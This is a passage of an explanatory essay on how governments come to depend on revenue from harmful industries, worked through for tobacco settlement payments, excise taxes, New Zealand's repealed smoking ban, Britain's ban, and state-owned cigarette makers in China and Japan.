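# Government dependence on profitable hazardous industries: tobacco, oil and AI

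## What it means for a government to depend on a harmful industry

In the 1990s, US states sued the largest cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Forty-six states settled in 1998 under the Master Settlement Agreement, which gives them annual payments with no end date. The payments shrink when Americans buy fewer cigarettes. The states could spend the money on anything, according to *Tobacco Settlement* (2001), a report by the congressional auditor, GAO, and many came to rely on the payments.

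A government depends on an industry when the industry's decline would cost it revenue, growth or household wealth that it could not easily replace. If the industry also does serious harm, the officials responsible for limiting that harm work for a government that benefits from the industry. Tobacco and oil have long put governments in this position. AI now contributes to tax receipts, growth figures and stock prices, and may be putting them in the same position.

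### Industries, restraints and stakes

A hazardous industry is one whose ordinary, profitable operation imposes serious harm or risk on people other than its owners. A leak at a chemical plant is a malfunction, but a cigarette harms its user even when it works as intended. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* reports that smoking kills 480,000 Americans early each year. Oil does much of its damage when customers burn it. Much of the worry about AI concerns harm that has not happened yet, which is why the definition includes risk.

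A restraint is any public measure that limits an industry's scale, speed or products, from a safety rule to a ban. A government can lose from a restraint in at least three ways. Its fiscal stake is the public revenue it would lose if the industry shrank. Its growth stake is the output and employment it expects to lose. Its wealth stake is the household, pension and public wealth that would lose value if the industry's prospects worsened.

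The stakes overlap, so adding them up counts some losses twice. A coal miner's layoff, for example, counts as both a lost job and lost income tax. The stakes also affect different people. A budget office notices a fall in excise (a tax on the sale of a particular product, usually charged per unit) before most voters do. The growth stake can be small nationally but very large locally. *How Should Governments Use Revenue from Corrective Taxes?* (Marron and Morris, 2016) makes this point about a US carbon tax, which would fall hardest on isolated rural areas where a single industry may dominate the local economy. The wealth stake can change fastest, because share prices respond to what investors expect a government to do.

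### Lobbying, capture and corrective taxes

A government can depend on an industry even without lobbying, in which companies spend money to change what officials do. *Conflicts of interest and the role of governments in tobacco control* (Campins Bover, Huber and colleagues, 2025) lists the tobacco industry's methods, including campaign donations, the movement of staff between companies and government, and research that plays down the danger. A country that banned every donation and turned away every lobbyist would still collect cigarette tax, and would still have to replace that money if people stopped smoking.

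Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than dependence. The economist George Stigler thought regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes him and extends the worry to AI companies, which know more than their regulators and change their products quickly. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think scholars have diagnosed capture much too freely. On their definition, the rules must repeatedly move away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". That last condition separates capture from dependence. A finance minister may block a smoking ban to protect next year's budget, which is what cigarette makers would want, even if none of them lobbied for it.

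In Bangladesh, senior civil servants have sat on the board of British American Tobacco's local company. People interviewed for *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'* worried about the directors' fees as well as the access this gave the company. They also pointed to the favourable tax treatment of tobacco companies, which counts somewhat against a purely fiscal explanation of the government's dependence, since a government that cared only about revenue would have a reason to tax the companies more.

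Corrective taxes are the hardest to tell apart from dependence, because the same excise can be corrective and create dependence. A corrective tax is meant to get people to buy less by making them face costs that the market price leaves out, whether harm to bystanders or harm to themselves that they underestimate. Marron and Morris contrast this with taxes that governments enact mainly for the money, such as hotel taxes that fall largely on visitors. Whether a government comes to depend on a corrective tax is determined less by the purpose written into the law than by what the government has promised to do with the proceeds. Marron and Morris observe that a successful tobacco tax may eventually raise less money, which makes it a poor match for a permanent tax cut. It is an equally poor match for a permanent spending programme. In British research that Marron and Morris cite, many people opposed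 taxes on cigarettes, alcohol and unhealthy food, partly because they thought the government mainly wanted revenue.

A government that depends on a harmful industry can still benefit from some restraints on it. *Sin Taxes* (Haile, 2011), a law article on American states and tobacco money, cites estimates that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes cuts consumption by 3% to 6%. Suppose a $10 pack includes $4 of tax, and the government adds another dollar, raising the price by 10%. Sales fall by at most 6%, so the government collects at least $4.70 for every $4.00 it collected before. A finance ministry that depends on cigarette revenue can therefore be keen to raise the tax, even though this reduces smoking. Dependence creates a conflict over measures that reduce smoking without raising money, such as a ban, a limit on nicotine or a good programme to help people quit.

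### How exposed is a budget?

A rough measure of a government's fiscal stake in a restraint on an industry is the product of three numbers: the industry's share of public revenue, the fraction of that revenue the restraint would cut, and the fraction of the loss the government could not replace from other sources.

exposure = share × cut × (1 − fraction replaced)

Two invented governments illustrate the difference. The first draws 2% of its revenue from the industry, faces a restraint that would cut that income by 30%, and can replace half of what it loses. Its exposure is 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.3% of the budget. The second draws 60% of its revenue from the industry, faces the same 30% cut, and can replace only a tenth of the loss. Its exposure is 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.90, or 16.2%. On a budget of $100 billion, the first government has to find $300 million and the second $16.2 billion, which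 is 54 times as much. Most of the gap comes from the second government's revenue share, which is 30 times as large, and the rest from having so little else to tax. Heavy reliance on one industry and a lack of other things to tax tend to occur together, as they do in oil-dependent states.

This measure of dependence applies to a government and a specific policy together. A safety rule that doesn't affect sales would barely reduce the government's revenue from the industry, however large the industry's share of total revenue.

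Replacement revenue, the money from other sources that can make up for what the industry used to pay, is the hardest of the numbers to estimate. Some of it arrives without any new law. The FDA classes lost excise as a transfer rather than a cost to society, since people who stop buying cigarettes spend or save the money elsewhere, and governments tax some of that. Marron and Morris report that official US estimators expect a new federal excise to reduce income and payroll tax revenue by about 25% of what the excise raises. If the same rule holds in reverse, a federal government that loses a dollar of excise gets roughly a quarter of it back.

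The formula leaves out public spending on the harm itself, and whether the harm raises or lowers public spending overall is disputed. Haile reports an official estimate that smoking accounted for about $96 billion a year in US health spending in the early 2000s, but also calculations that smokers' early deaths saved the federal government almost $35 billion a year, and the states almost $10 billion, in care and pensions they did not live to claim. Excise revenue, by contrast, appears in the current year's accounts, where legislators can see it.

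A payment's average share of revenue can also understate a government's dependence on it, because even a small share may be the money that balances the budget. In the state budget crisis of 2003, according to Haile, California put about 75% of its settlement payments toward its shortfall, Wisconsin almost 80% and Idaho over 90%. For those legislatures, a better measure of dependence was the spending they would have had to cut, or the taxes they would have had to raise, without that money.

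How fast the revenue falls also matters. Pew Charitable Trusts (2010) reported a 16% drop in the states' settlement payments in a single year, when federally taxed cigarette sales had been falling by an average of about 3% a year over the previous decade. A finance department can plan for a 3% annual decline. Trouble can also start before revenue falls, if legislators have already committed the money. Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Tobacco Payout May Be Smaller Than Expected* (1999) describes Massachusetts, which had 150,000 fewer smokers than in 1993. This was good news for health officials but a possible problem for legislators, who had put $22.8 million of settlement money into the next budget for anti-smoking programmes. Fewer smokers could mean less money for those programmes.

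The government that regulates an industry may not be the one that loses the most revenue. In January 2025 the FDA proposed to cap the nicotine in cigarettes at a level too low to sustain addiction. It estimated that the cap would reduce excise revenue by about $4.1 billion a year for the federal government and $8.4 billion a year for the states, so two-thirds of the loss would fall on governments that do not write the rule. A federal agency can be fairly indifferent to a loss that alarms state treasurers, and a national average would hide this difference. The FDA also estimated benefits of about $1.1 trillion a year, nearly ninety times the combined loss of excise, but most of that figure is the value it places on longer lives, which is not government revenue.

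When a government depends on revenue from an industry, opponents of a restraint can use that dependence in their lobbying. Chmura's *Economic Impact of FDA Nicotine Limit*, a consultancy's study for a trade association of tobacco retailers, estimated that state and local governments would lose $21.6 billion a year, a figure that includes other taxes and $5.6 billion in settlement payments. The retailers' most persuasive argument to a state may be that it would lose revenue.

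### A stake and its effect on policy

None of this shows that governments let their stakes influence their decisions. Medicine has had to make the same distinction, between having a stake and being influenced by it, for doctors who take money from drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, guidance from the US scientific advisory body, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence on someone's judgment. The conflict exists whether or not the money has swayed anyone. According to the guidance, outsiders can seldom establish motives, and the motives behind institutional decisions are usually even harder to determine.

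Haile applies the idea to states and suggests that it may partly explain why they spent so little on helping people quit smoking. Budget pressure could also explain the low spending, since a legislature with a deficit has a reason to cut such programmes even if the state earns nothing from cigarettes.

Better evidence would include officials giving lost revenue as their reason in documents written at the time of the decision, or ministries dividing according to who receives the money. Higashi, Khuong and colleagues (2011) looked for such divisions in *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* by interviewing and surveying people involved in a proposed tobacco law. The health, trade and finance ministries were the main players, and the state owned most of the industry. The most convincing evidence would be a comparison in which exposure differs and little else does, such as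 a government that tightens its rules after selling its cigarette company, or neighbouring governments with similar politics and very different revenue.

Weak regulation of an industry that a government profits from is not enough to show dependence. Ethiopia's government owned the country's only tobacco producer while its parliament took 11 years to pass the bill ratifying the international tobacco-control treaty. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists that ownership among the obstacles, but it also lists a lack of political commitment, and one country's experience is not enough to determine how much each contributed. Most of Carpenter and Moss's standard for claims of capture also applies to claims of dependence. Anyone making such a claim should state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the suspected cause was strong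 enough to explain at least part of the movement. The difference is that the suspected cause of dependence is the government's concern for its own money rather than the industry's effort.

One episode comes close to meeting the test. In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and required a $12 billion bond for the company to appeal. According to KFF Health News' *$12B Bond Could Affect Philip Morris Settlement Payments*, the company's general counsel then wrote to the state attorneys general that it was "presently uncertain" whether Philip Morris could make the $2.6 billion settlement payment due in April. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, called this an attempt to "bully and blackmail the states".

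Thirty-seven attorneys general asked the judge to set a bond that would "avoid any adverse effect on payments to the states". In their brief, they warned of "a substantial, immediate, and unexpected revenue shortfall", according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. They denied that they were protecting Philip Morris and said they spoke for the people whom the payments helped. A week later the judge ordered the company to place $6 billion in escrow toward the bond, and Philip Morris said it would pay the states. St. Louis Public Radio (2003) reported that the smokers' lawyer thought the attorneys general had helped to sway the judge, though the lawyer had just lost on this point and was not a neutral observer.

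The states put their reason in writing, which is about the best evidence of motive one could expect. The evidence of an effect on policy is weaker. The brief concerned a bond and changed no tobacco-control laws, and Washington's attorney general could point to a 36% fall in smoking among the state's 12th graders. The same officials told Philip Morris that they would sue if it missed the payment.

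Not every state with money at risk signed the brief. California, Florida, Illinois, New York and Texas stayed out, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. Florida and Texas had separate settlements, so the threatened payment was not theirs. California is a stronger example because it stood to lose $330.7 million, the most of any state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*.

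## Cigarette taxes and state tobacco companies

American states receive money from a lawsuit settlement, but most governments that profit from cigarettes do so by taxing them, and some also own the company that makes them. Excise revenue is the tax per pack multiplied by the number of packs sold legally. If legal sales fall and the tax stays the same, revenue falls in proportion, so the treasury has a financial interest in keeping sales up.

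Economists use the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales for each 1% rise in price, to describe how buyers respond to a tax rise. Suppose a pack costs $8, including $2 of tax, and the elasticity is −0.4. If the government adds $1 of tax and the makers pass it on in full, the price rises by 12.5% and sales fall by 0.4 × 12.5%, or 5%. For every 100 packs they used to sell, shops now sell 95, and tax revenue rises from $200 to $285, an increase of 42.5%.

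Now suppose the government leaves the tax at $2 and passes a rule, perhaps a limit on nicotine, that cuts sales by 30%, to 70 packs. The rule reduces smoking six times as much as the tax rise did, but the government collects $140, which is 30% less than before.

If the government both passes the rule and adds the $1 of tax, shops sell about 66.5 packs and the government collects $199.50, almost exactly what it collected at the start. The extra tax from smokers who keep buying would make up for nearly all the revenue lost from those who stop.

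That only works while tax rises still bring in money. When a per-pack tax rises by 1%, the price rises by 1% times the tax's share of the price, and sales fall by that amount times the elasticity. Revenue grows as long as the elasticity (ignoring the minus sign) multiplied by the tax's share is less than one. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1, so the treasury could raise the tax much further. Britain has less scope to do this. According to *Tobacco duties*, a guide from the OBR, the UK's official budget forecaster, the duty on 20 cigarettes is £7.07 plus 16.5% of the retail price, with 20% VAT on top. The total tax on a £15 pack is about £12. The OBR expects faster increases in duty to raise only a little more money, because smokers will buy less.

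New Zealand may have passed the point where raising tobacco tax increases revenue. It raised its tobacco excise by 10% a year between 2010 and 2020, but receipts fell from NZ$1,980 million in 2018/19 to NZ$1,666 million in 2022/23, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Options to repeal amendments to the Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Act* (2024), a set of cabinet documents. Some of that fall came after the big increases had ended, so it doesn't prove that the increases reduced revenue, but it does show that a treasury cannot count on tax rises to make up for falling sales indefinitely.

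### How much of the budget comes from tobacco

Tobacco taxes provide a small share of government revenue in rich countries. The OBR estimates that tobacco duties will raise £8 billion in 2025-26, or 0.6% of UK government receipts. The FDA expects the US federal government to lose excise revenue under a nicotine cap, but the loss would be less than 0.1% of total federal revenue of about $5 trillion. The states would lose more, and their budgets are much smaller.

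China depends far more on tobacco revenue than Britain does. Its state tobacco monopoly generated about $244 billion in profit and tax in 2025, or around 7% of national government revenue, according to *China Smoking Habit Fuels Government Revenue*, a summary in the trade newsletter World Trade Scanner. A measure that cut cigarette sales by 30% would put at risk about 2.1% of China's government revenue, before any replacement revenue, compared with only 0.18% of Britain's.

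These percentages suggest that Britain or New Zealand could give up cigarette revenue without much trouble. Both governments have tried to end sales to everyone born after a set date, but New Zealand has since abandoned the policy.

### New Zealand's ban and its repeal

New Zealand's law took effect in January 2023, though its main provisions were to start later. From 1 January 2027, it would have banned shops from selling smoked tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. Two other measures would have affected existing smokers sooner. The number of shops selling tobacco was to drop from about 6,000 to 600 or fewer in July 2024, and from April 2025 cigarettes were to contain no more than 0.8 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, almost 95% less than usual.

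The effect on the budget was public knowledge. In May 2023 the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour (2023) pointed out that the Treasury's forecast of NZ$1.71 billion in tobacco excise for 2026 did not yet allow for the nicotine limit. It guessed that the limit would halve this revenue, which would turn a forecast surplus of NZ$600 million into a deficit of NZ$255 million. The calculation was rough and took 20 minutes, and the blog said it was not criticising the policy. But even a minor tax can matter a good deal when a government has promised a surplus smaller than the revenue from it.

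The Treasury lowered its forecasts before the election that October to include the lost excise. Any government that repealed the law could then count the recovered excise as new revenue.

The National Party won the election but needed the support of two smaller parties, ACT and New Zealand First. National had planned to pay for tax cuts partly with a tax on foreign house buyers. New Zealand First made National drop that tax, leaving a funding gap of NZ$740 million a year, according to the NZ Herald. The coalition agreements of 24 November 2023 also promised to repeal the smoking measures.

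The next day, RNZ's *Smokefree law changes a 'completely backwards step'* (2023) reported a television interview in which Nicola Willis, the incoming finance minister, said that the smaller parties were "insistent" on repeal and that the smoking law "had a significant impact on the government books", worth about a billion dollars. RNZ took this as an admission that the repeal would fund tax cuts. DW's *New Zealand's new PM to scrap 'generational smoking ban'* reported that Christopher Luxon, the new prime minister, said the revenue was "not the motivation for doing it". Luxon argued that the ban would create a black market, but he added that such a market "would be largely untaxed", which is partly a point about revenue.

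The cabinet agreed to the repeal on 18 December. Casey Costello, the associate health minister, gave reasons unrelated to the budget: the remaining tobacco shops might attract more robberies, staff would struggle to enforce an age limit that rose every year, and smokers might turn to illegal cigarettes. Health officials told Costello that warnings about illicit trade were a common tobacco industry tactic, and that research they had commissioned had so far found evidence that the trade was declining. They advised keeping some of the measures.

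According to the same cabinet paper, repeal might add NZ$1.5 billion to tax revenue over the four years to June 2028. That averages NZ$375 million a year, or about half of the gap left by the foreign buyers' tax. Parliament passed the repeal in early 2024. The law firm Russell McVeagh notes in its summary, *Government implements its commitment to reverse regulation of smoked tobacco products*, that the government said it was still committed to the old goal of cutting smoking below 5%.

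Few governments have come closer to saying that they needed the money. The finance minister, Willis, publicly mentioned the revenue a day after the coalition deal. But the revenue may not have decided the matter, because by Willis's own account the smaller parties were insisting on repeal, and they might have got it anyway. The coalition also later cut the tax on heated tobacco products, which a government trying only to maximise tobacco revenue would not have done. Health Coalition Aotearoa's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that Labour's health spokesperson, Ayesha Verrall, put that tax break at "hundreds of millions of dollars". Most likely, National's partners wanted the repeal and the revenue made it easy for National to agree.

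The birth-date ban also accounts for little of the money. The Treasury's NZ$1.5 billion covered all three measures, and the ban would have operated for only the last 18 months of the period. By June 2028 it would have affected nobody older than 19. Very few people that young smoke. Xinhua's *New Zealand daily smoking rate falls below 6 pct for 1st time* (2026) reports a daily rate of 0.3% among 15- to 17-year-olds. Nearly all the recovered revenue must have come from dropping the nicotine limit and the planned cut in the number of shops.

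Daily smoking among adults has kept falling since the coalition's repeal, from 6.8% in 2022/23 to 5.9% in 2025/26, although the rate was still 13.9% among Māori. The tax base is shrinking too, so the repeal has not secured the revenue for long. In *Legal tobacco sales fall*, Farrar (2026) quotes Costello as saying that the volume of legal tobacco sales fell by more than 20% in 2025, probably in part because of black-market cigarettes.

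The ban may still return. Labour promised in August 2026 to restore it, along with licences for tobacco sellers. Final election results on 27 November left the governing coalition without a majority, so Luxon needed support from the centrist Opportunity Party, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

### Britain's ban

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed a ban with the same birth-date cutoff as New Zealand's on 4 October 2023. Seven weeks later, New Zealand's coalition agreed to drop its ban. Reuters' *The world's first smoking ban is being scrapped* (2023) reported that Sarah Jackson, a tobacco researcher at University College London, worried the reversal might make policymakers in England think again. But the British ban survived a change of government and became law in the Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026. According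 to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, since updated), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date New Zealand had chosen for its own ban.

Ministers argued for the bill on health grounds. In the Commons in March 2026, the minister in charge cited around 80,000 deaths a year and called the bill the most significant public health measure since the 2007 ban on smoking in public places, according to Westminster Brief. The UK government estimated benefits of £20.5 billion over 30 years, including less pressure on the health service, higher productivity and the value of better health. After subtracting costs such as shops' lost profits and age checks, it estimated a net benefit of £18.6 billion.

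When asked in Parliament how much revenue it would lose each year from 2028, HM Treasury gave no figure. It said that the official forecast would cover this once the policy was final, and that the ban would "save the NHS billions over the long-term".

The OBR has since estimated that the ban will reduce receipts by an amount that grows each year and reaches £0.1 billion in 2029-30. That is a little over 1% of what tobacco duties raise now, and less than 0.01% of all government receipts. New Zealand's Treasury had estimated that the country's three measures would cost an average of 22% of a year's tobacco excise. Britain did not restrict nicotine levels and let existing adult smokers keep buying cigarettes, so its Treasury stood to lose far less revenue in the next few years.

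For that reason Britain is a weaker counterexample to dependence than it first appears. Government modelling predicts that the ban will cut cigarette sales by 4.4 billion packs between 2027 and 2056, according to *Historic smokefree generation law will protect 4 million young people*, a statement from the British anti-smoking charity ASH. At today's rate, the fixed part of the duty on those packs would come to about £31 billion, or roughly £1 billion a year. Most of that loss will fall on finance ministers who have not yet taken office. Britain has shown that a government will give up cigarette revenue slowly and mostly at its successors' expense, but not whether one would accept a sudden loss.

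The Treasury had also faced much larger losses without any ban. *Tobacco* (Murray, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, reported that duty receipts fell by 12% between 2022/23 and 2023/24. Since November 2022 the OBR has cut its forecast of receipts for 2027-28 by £2.7 billion, partly because smokers have moved to vapes and to heated tobacco, which the government taxes less. The predicted loss from the ban in 2029-30 is one twenty-seventh of that cut.

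The UK government has kept raising the tax. It plans to increase duty rates by two percentage points more than inflation each year until 2029, and it added a one-off increase in October 2026 to coincide with a new duty on vaping. Without that increase, the vaping duty might have led some people to return to cigarettes. A health ministry would want the one-off increase, which also brings the Treasury some extra money.

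### When the state owns the company

A government that owns a cigarette company gets profit as well as tax. If the maker of the $8 pack in the earlier example earns $1 of profit on it, a state that owns the whole company makes $3 a pack rather than $2. The rule that cuts sales by 30% then costs the state $90 for every 100 packs previously sold, instead of $60. A state with a one-third stake loses $70 if the company pays out all its profit. Ownership also ties some of the state's wealth to the value of the company's shares.

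China's tobacco regulator, the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, also oversees the state-owned cigarette maker, the China National Tobacco Corporation. Summarised Essays (2026), a site that condenses journalism, treats the two as the same entity and blames this for more than a decade of weak tobacco control. China's leader, Xi Jinping, quit smoking and told World Health Organization officials that he felt much better for it. He has since gained more power than any Chinese leader in decades, but the country still has no national ban on smoking indoors.

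The government's recent decisions are consistent with seeing the monopoly as a source of money. Caixin Global's *China appoints taxation veteran to head state tobacco monopoly* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it chose Yao Laiying, a former deputy head of the national tax administration, to run the monopoly. An earlier head, Ling Chengxing, had received a 16-year prison sentence in an anti-corruption campaign, so the party may simply have wanted a reliable outsider. The government has also been taking a larger share of state companies' profits. Wang (2026), in *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt*, reports that payments from centrally owned companies rose by nearly 79% in 2025, to 375 billion yuan ($54.3 billion), and that tobacco pays the highest rate, 35% of profit after tax. Since the rest of the profit stays in the company, the figure of 7% of government revenue somewhat overstates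 what reaches the budget.

World Trade Scanner reports that cigarette consumption in China rose by 39% between 2003 and 2023, while it fell by 26% in the rest of the world. People in China now smoke about 2.4 trillion cigarettes a year, nearly half the global total, even though the share of adults who smoke has slowly declined.

The Chinese government's interest in tobacco revenue explains the lack of an indoor smoking ban better than it explains the low price of cigarettes. An average pack costs about $3, roughly a third of the American price. In the example of the $8 pack, a state that owned the whole company would still gain from a $1 tax increase because it would make $4 on each of 95 packs, or $380, up from $300. China could probably collect more by charging more, and smoking would fall. Something else must be keeping prices low. The government may worry about how hundreds of millions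 of smokers would react, or about farmers and factory workers in tobacco-growing provinces.

Japan's government owns much less of its cigarette company, but the Japan Tobacco Inc. Act requires the state to keep at least a third of the shares and the finance minister to approve any offering of new ones, according to Japan Tobacco's *Integrated Report 2026* (2026). Japan Tobacco lists the minister as holding 666,885,200 shares at the end of 2025, by far the largest stake. Every ¥100 of dividend per share brings the ministry about ¥67 billion.

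The government has also sold shares to raise cash. *Japan Tobacco Group*, a Tobacco Tactics profile by researchers who monitor the industry, reports that the government cut its holding to 50% in 2004, then to the legal minimum after the 2011 earthquake to help pay for the recovery. A finance ministry that may need to sell shares in an emergency has a reason to care about their price, regardless of its views on smoking.

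Smoking in Japan has declined a lot since the early 2000s, but the national smoke-free law still allows it in many small bars and restaurants. Japan Tobacco also has considerable official respectability. BMJ's *Japan Tobacco certified as a Healthy Company* (2026), a post on a tobacco-control journal's blog, reports that a scheme recognising 500 large employers for looking after their staff's health has included the company every year since the scheme began in 2017.

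China, where the state owns the whole tobacco company, appears to have done worse than Japan, where it owns a third. Comparing the two cannot show whether ownership is the reason, because they also differ in income, politics and how freely campaigners can operate, and Japan's stake used to be larger. A better test would be whether one country's rules tightened as its stake shrank.

### Does smoking cost the state more than it pays?

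Health campaigners reply that a treasury misjudges its own interest by protecting cigarette sales if smoking costs the government more than it brings in. Deborah Arnott, then chief executive of ASH, told Reuters in 2023 that smoking cost Britain's public finances nearly double what tobacco taxes raised. In New Zealand, public health experts said the repealed law would have saved the health system NZ$1.3 billion over 20 years.

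How smoking's costs compare with tobacco revenue depends on whose costs are counted. The UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill impact assessment* (2024) cites an ASH estimate that smoking costs society in England more than £17 billion a year, including £14 billion in lost productivity as smokers fall ill, lose their jobs or die early. Workers and their employers bear most of this productivity loss. The Treasury bears only the part it would have collected in tax, plus any extra benefits it pays. The remaining costs come to a little over £3 billion, well below the £8 billion that tobacco duties raise across the UK. Supporting Arnott's claim would require a broader count of lost taxes and extra benefits than this estimate provides.

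Early deaths improve the treasury's balance further by reducing pension spending. Haile's American figures for those savings are old, and people who dislike the conclusion have every reason to question them. Researchers who supported New Zealand's law provide more persuasive evidence. Their modelling, published by the Public Health Communication Centre, found that the full package would leave the government US$11.5 billion worse off by 2050, because it would collect less excise and pay pensions for longer. The researchers had nothing to gain from that result, since it gave the law's opponents an argument.

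Even a government that gained money in the long run from people quitting smoking would lose money at first. Excise revenue falls as soon as people stop buying cigarettes, while many of the illnesses they avoid would have appeared decades later. In Britain, the modelling that predicts 4.4 billion fewer packs also predicts £6.6 billion of healthcare savings, about a fifth of the £31 billion in lost duty. The comparison is rough, because the two totals may not cover the same years and the Treasury will tax some of what people buy instead of cigarettes, but only a very large error would make the savings exceed the lost revenue.

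None of this makes smoking good for a country. Most people would count a longer life as a benefit, and Britain's £20.5 billion estimate includes it as one, but a finance ministry sees it mainly as more pension to pay. Less smoking also saves people money. InSight+ (2024), an Australian medical magazine, published an estimate that under the law New Zealanders would have spent US$22.4 billion less on tobacco by 2040, while the government would have collected US$10.3 billion less in excise.

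The New Zealand modelling found that citizens' incomes would rise by a total of US$31 billion by 2050. The government could have covered its US$11.5 billion shortfall by collecting 37% of that gain in tax, and the public would still have been richer as well as healthier. But this would have meant raising some other tax, and the coalition that repealed the law had promised to cut taxes.

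## Bonds backed by tobacco settlement payments

Besides excise taxes, most American states collect money from cigarettes through the Master Settlement Agreement, the 1998 contract with the largest manufacturers. The manufacturers recover the cost by charging smokers more, so to a smoker the settlement works like another tax on each pack. Unlike with a tax, each state receives a fixed percentage of a sum that depends on national sales. Many states and cities have also sold their future payments to investors. Such a sale can reduce a government's stake in smoking if the investors bear the loss when people smoke less, though critics often say that these sales gave governments a stake.

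### How the payments are calculated

The calculation starts from a base amount, which has been $9 billion a year since 2018, according to the California Attorney General's copy of the *Master Settlement Agreement*. An independent auditor first raises this amount for inflation. The California Attorney General's *Tobacco Manufacturers* explains that the yearly increase is 3% or the rise in consumer prices, whichever is greater, and that the increases compound. By April 2026, these increases had added 144% to the base amount, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Calculation of Inflation Adjustment Under MSA Exhibit C* (2026).

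The auditor then reduces the total to account for lost sales. The manufacturers that first signed the agreement shipped 475.7 billion cigarettes in 1997, according to *Tobacco Settlement and Securitization and Repurchase Transactions* (Wynn and Drilias, 2019), a guide for Wisconsin's legislators. In 2025 they shipped 109.9 billion, according to NAAG's *MSAI Shipments and Total Market 1999 2025* (2026). The payment is 0.98% smaller for every 1% that shipments are below their 1997 level.

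payment = base × (1 + inflation adjustment) × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − shipments ÷ 1997 shipments)]

For April 2026 this is $9 billion × 2.444 × 0.246, or about $5.4 billion. The auditor subtracts about 11% because four states had settled separately. That leaves $4.8 billion, before smaller adjustments and payments from manufacturers that joined later.

Suppose shipments fall by 4% in a year when consumer prices rise by 2%. The 3% floor applies, so the next payment is 0.96 × 1.03, or 98.9%, of the last one, and the states lose 1.1%. The 0.98 in the formula reduces that loss to about 0.8% at current sales. Payments shrink only if shipments fall by more than about 3% a year, because the charge on each cigarette rises by at least 3% a year. Johnson, Kioko and Abbas (2013), in *Tobacco Securitization & Public Spending*, compare the settlement to a cigarette tax increase that no legislature had to pass.

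The floor has not prevented payments from falling recently. Shipments by the original manufacturers fell by 9.4% in 2025, which reduced the states' payments by about 6% under this formula. Alabama's payment fell by 5.6%, from $91.8 million to $86.7 million, according to NAAG's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21 2026* (2026). The lower payment was 27% smaller than Alabama's 2022 payment.

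A state's own smokers hardly affect its settlement payments. If a state with 2% of the country's cigarette sales and 2% of the settlement money halved smoking within its borders, national sales would fall by 1% and its payment by roughly the same percentage, while its cigarette excise revenue would fall by half. The settlement therefore gives a state little reason to protect smoking at home, but much more reason to worry about a federal rule that would cut sales everywhere, such as the nicotine limit the FDA proposed in 2025.

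### Manufacturers outside the agreement

Companies that never joined the settlement owe nothing under it, so they can sell cigarettes for less. The states agreed to share the cost if this took business from the companies that had joined. If the participating companies' combined market share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, and an economic consultancy finds that the settlement was a significant cause, their payments fall by 3% for each further point lost. If their share fell from 99% to 92%, the loss beyond the two-point allowance would be five points, and they could pay 15% less. The rate changes for very large losses.

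A state avoids the cut by passing a law that removes outside manufacturers' cost advantage and enforcing it diligently. States that fail to do so bear that state's share of the cut as well as their own. The usual law makes outside manufacturers put money in escrow for each cigarette they sell. In Wisconsin the deposit is a little under two cents, before adjustment for inflation. A manufacturer gets its money back after 25 years unless the state has won a claim against it.

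The participating companies have claimed the reduction for every year since 2003, and states have argued that they enforced their laws. The first arbitration took until 2013. By 2017 the companies had withheld $191.3 million from Wisconsin or paid it into a disputed account, and the state had recovered $30.1 million, according to Wynn and Drilias. New York settled in 2015, recovering about $701 million in exchange for giving the companies a yearly credit. The credit is based on the number of packs from outside manufacturers that Native American reservations sell to people who are not tribal members.

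Under these terms, a state can lose money when smokers switch to a cheaper brand from a company outside the settlement, even if they smoke as much as before. Escrow laws are probably good for health, since cheap cigarettes encourage smoking, but they also commit the states to defending the market share of the companies they sued.

### How New York City sold its payments

To securitize its settlement payments, a government sells the right to receive them in exchange for cash raised by issuing bonds. New York City was the first to do this, according to a history by the city's Comptroller, its chief financial officer. In the late 1990s the city was close to its debt limit under the state constitution, and it would have had to halt much of its construction if it could not borrow more.

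In November 1999 the city sold all of its future settlement payments, about 3.4% of the national total, to a new corporation called TSASC. TSASC was legally separate from the city, so its debts did not count toward the limit. It sold $709 million of bonds and gave the city $604 million of the proceeds for capital projects. Most of the rest went into a reserve or covered the first interest payments. From then on, a trustee collected the settlement money, paid the bondholders and passed the remainder to the city.

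The bonds were rated about as highly as the city's ordinary bonds, and often higher. Investors still demanded roughly 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points more interest, which suggests they trusted the settlement payments less than the rating agencies did.

To get those ratings, TSASC had promised to hold back the city's leftover money if any of several "trapping events" occurred. These included a steep fall in cigarette sales, a large manufacturer losing its investment-grade credit rating, and outside manufacturers taking more than 7% of the market. Nobody expected any of them to happen. In June 2003 the rating agency Moody's downgraded R.J. Reynolds, and the outsiders' share also passed 7%. The trustee began keeping part of the city's money to build a reserve equal to a quarter of the value of the bonds. That September, TSASC announced that it would issue no more bonds. It had planned to sell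 about $2.8 billion in four rounds, and had sold $1.2 billion in two.

By mid-2005 the trustee had trapped $128.6 million. TSASC replaced all its bonds in February 2006, under a new contract that did not let the trustee trap money. Bondholders now had a claim on 37.4% of the settlement payments, and the other 62.6% went to the city. The city received $555 million in 2008, including the trapped money and two years of payments that TSASC had kept back.

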